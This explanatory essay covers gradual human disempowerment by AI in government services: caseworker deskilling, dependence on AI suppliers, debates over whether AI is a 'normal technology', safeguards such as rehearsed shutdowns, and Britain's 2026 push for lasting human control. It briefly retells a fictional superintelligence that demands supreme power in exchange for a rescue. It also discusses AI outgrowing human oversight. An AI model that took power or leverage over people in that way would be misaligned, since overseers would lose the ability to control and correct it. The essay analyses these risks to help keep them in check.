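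The argument from competition is much stronger for military and economic decisions than for most public services. A slow shipping company can lose customers to faster rivals, but a slow benefits office can't, because claimants can't take their claims to another country. Public agencies do face other pressures. Finance ministries compare their costs, and the United Arab Emirates is judging its ministers partly by how fast they adopt AI agents. A parliament could change those incentives without putting the country at a disadvantage, which it can't easily do for its army.

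Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may own, and tax the income it produces. They expect these laws to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a law costs companies, the harder they will work to get around it, and a country that obeys the law may lose influence to one that ignores it.

### Losing the skills to take over

People stop learning a job, and employers stop teaching it, once they expect AI to do it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can start before the AI is good enough to do the job. Carvalho adds that learners will have fewer skilled people to copy. He points out that most discussions compare AI with a fixed human standard, but that standard could fall.

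Suppose an office has 40 caseworkers who each decide 250 claims a year, or 10,000 in total. It introduces an AI system and stops replacing people who leave. If 12% of the caseworkers leave each year, the office changes as follows.

| Years since the AI arrived | Caseworkers left | Claims they could decide by hand in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 21 | 5,300 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,800 |

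The council has the same right to cancel the system in every row of the table, but after five years it would have to recruit and train 19 people before returning to the old method. The table also makes no allowance for lost skill among the remaining caseworkers, which is optimistic if they have decided almost no claims themselves since the system arrived.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that unused skills fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else could explain part of the drop. But the drop appeared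 within a few months, which makes lost skills the best supported of the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### States that need their citizens less

A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its people educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income. Rulers of such states depend less on citizens and can use the money to keep powerful groups loyal.

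They make a similar argument about force. A government has to avoid outraging the families of its soldiers and police, and individual officers can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove both limits. A state might also predict protests and stop them before they grow, which would rule out revolution even as a last resort.

People could also gradually lose control of the law. AI systems might draft and interpret statutes so complicated that citizens needed another AI to understand them. Politicians would keep the formal authority to pass laws, but they would lose real authority because they would ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them.

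The comparison with oil is less decisive than it sounds. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil and mineral income to make them less democratic. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because governments treat them well for their votes even though they no longer work or serve in the army. The comparison isn't perfect, since working people expect to become pensioners, but a vote evidently keeps some of its power when the voter is no longer useful.

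Kulveit and colleagues worry most that a remedy for one problem can make another worse. If AI takes most jobs, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needs them for revenue. An independent fund that owned AI shares and paid everyone directly might avoid some of this dependence, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could abolish the fund.

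### Who can switch the system off?

Carvalho thinks people worry too much about whether humans will control AI and too little about *which* humans will. He retells a television story in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the US government a plan to end the national debt, on condition that officials follow it exactly. They don't, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt stands for the small elite that AI will make powerful, though most viewers think it stands for AI itself.

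In the scenario he explores, governments want growth and fear their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up large parts of the economy, then merge with the security services. Because so many businesses and governments rely on the AI companies' systems, the companies can punish a firm or even a country by denying it access. Elites who no longer need a healthy, educated workforce also have a reason to undo reforms such as public schooling.

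This kind of dependence gives a supplier power long before it cuts anyone off. Suppose losing its AI would cost a government £2 million a day. If the government needs two weeks to install a replacement, a cutoff would cost it about £28 million. If it needs two years, the cost would be almost £1.5 billion, and the supplier could demand a large part of that when the contract comes up for renewal. The government's legal right to end the contract would then be of very little use.

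Carvalho presents his scenario as an unlikely extreme, and notes that the concentration of economic power depends on how hard it is for other companies to catch up with the leaders. If good models are cheap and easy to swap, a government can leave its supplier. His other two worries, about elites abandoning reforms and people losing their skills, don't depend on competition between suppliers. For example, a ministry with ten competing suppliers may still have no staff who can do the work without AI.

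### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known argument against such fears is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work, and organisations will also need time to reorganise around AI. Progress in AI models is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people will hand important decisions to AI.

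Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep control without watching every decision. Engineers already limit what a system may access, build in automatic cut-offs and audit the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. People would then have real authority if they checked well, though automation bias makes this harder.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, because a lawyer or doctor can open a chatbot without waiting for an employer to rebuild anything. Later that year, members of both camps published a statement of their shared views. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that AI should not yet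 make important decisions or control critical systems.

Public agencies fit the picture of slow adoption fairly well, since they have budgets, procurement rules and old computers. The Emirati plan to move half of government services to AI agents within two years will be a useful test of how fast a determined government can go. But slow adoption is consistent with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about gradual change. The office in the table lost almost half of its caseworkers in five years, and that didn't require extraordinary AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a better reason to expect enough time for safeguards than to do without them.

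### Keeping a way back

**Expiry dates** make a government decide again whether to keep an AI system. If the law authorising the system lapses after two years, supporters have to win a vote to keep it, rather than opponents having to win one to end it. Legislators can still renew out of habit. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date also gives a government little real choice if its offices can't function without the system, because it will have to renew on whatever terms the supplier offers.

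**Staff who can do the work** make the other safeguards credible. The office with 21 remaining caseworkers could give them a random 5% of claims to decide without AI. That is 500 claims a year, or about two a month for each caseworker, and would take up the time of two full-time caseworkers. Nobody knows whether two a month is enough to maintain their skills. Aviation has had this problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because reliance on automation could erode their skills. The office would also have to keep training some new caseworkers, or the practice would end when the last experienced one left.

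**Rehearsed shutdowns** show whether staff could cope without the AI. About 40 new claims reach this office each working day. If it switches the AI off for ten working days and each of its 21 caseworkers decides one claim a day, they will finish 210 and leave 190 waiting. An office that handles urgent claims first could probably work this way for two weeks, but not for a year. The council could refuse to renew the system until it had seen the results of a test this long, since a rehearsal on one quiet afternoon would show very little.

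Britain has just had an unplanned test of a similar kind, though it was caused by a cyber attack and affected ordinary websites. In late November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which handles benefits, took some online services offline as a precaution. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), the department promised that regular benefits and pensions would be paid as normal. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reported that about 2.5 million daily payments would continue, but 8.4 million people could not reach the online accounts they use to manage their main benefit. Two days after detecting the attack, the department had no date for restoring access.

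Existing payments were easier to keep going than anything that depended on new information, because a computer can go on paying people what they already receive. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covers how to backdate a new claim, report a change and avoid a penalty while the systems are down. An agency that uses AI to make decisions could plan for the same difference by keeping existing payments on a simple, separate system and saving its trained staff for new claims and emergencies.

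**Public ownership** would stop a private supplier from withdrawing the system or exploiting the government's dependence on it, but it would not protect citizens from the government. Albania's Diella came from a state agency, and the agency's leaders still came under investigation for corruption. In Carvalho's scenario, the merger of AI companies with the state is part of the danger. A government that mainly fears its supplier could get much of the benefit of public ownership more cheaply by owning its data and test cases, keeping the right to run the model after the contract ends, and regularly trying out a rival's model. To protect citizens from the government, courts and voters need access to the system's records, whoever owns the system.

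These safeguards all cost money, and governments save money with AI largely by doing without the staff that the safeguards require. After several years without problems, a finance ministry will be tempted to cut them. The spending is easier to defend as insurance, and a government that refuses to fund the safeguards should stop describing its use of AI as reversible.

### Britain's call for lasting human control

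On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. His main concern was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had told him in a letter that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by the MP who questioned him, Burnham quotes the institute's belief, which it called highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee it. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

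Burnham wants international agreement on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

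Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the summit that November.

So far this binds no AI company and no other country. Burnham told the MPs that the principles should be "the start of a conversation". He has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but they can decline. Transparency is already a concern. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

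The government has also committed to a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British law on AI, and that the government has no timetable for a bill, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. The government plans to pass a cyber security bill with tougher rules for essential services such as health and energy. It has promised only to review whether those rules should apply to its own services, including the benefits system that had just been attacked.

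An agreement may be hard to get. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the United States said in September it would ask the G20 not to create any new bodies to govern AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as further obstacles. Barker (2026) warns in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. It could move earlier as well as later, since Burnham has accepted that governments may need to start on safeguards before the summit, according to Business Quarter. Britain has itself been cautious about such commitments. Wingate (2026) reports in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that by 22 September it had not signed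 a declaration led by Finland that called for AI to stay under human control.

The G20 can't force anyone to comply with what its members agree. Stan points out that the wording of its agreements still matters because governments cite it when they make their own rules. A sentence about human control in the Manchester Compact could help a parliament that wanted to require shutdown tests or trained staff.

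Burnham's principles would do less to prevent the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They mostly concern what AI developers do, and every developer could follow them while public agencies let their last experienced caseworkers retire. People could then tell when the AI was going wrong and have the right to step in, but the agencies would have no experienced caseworkers to take over.
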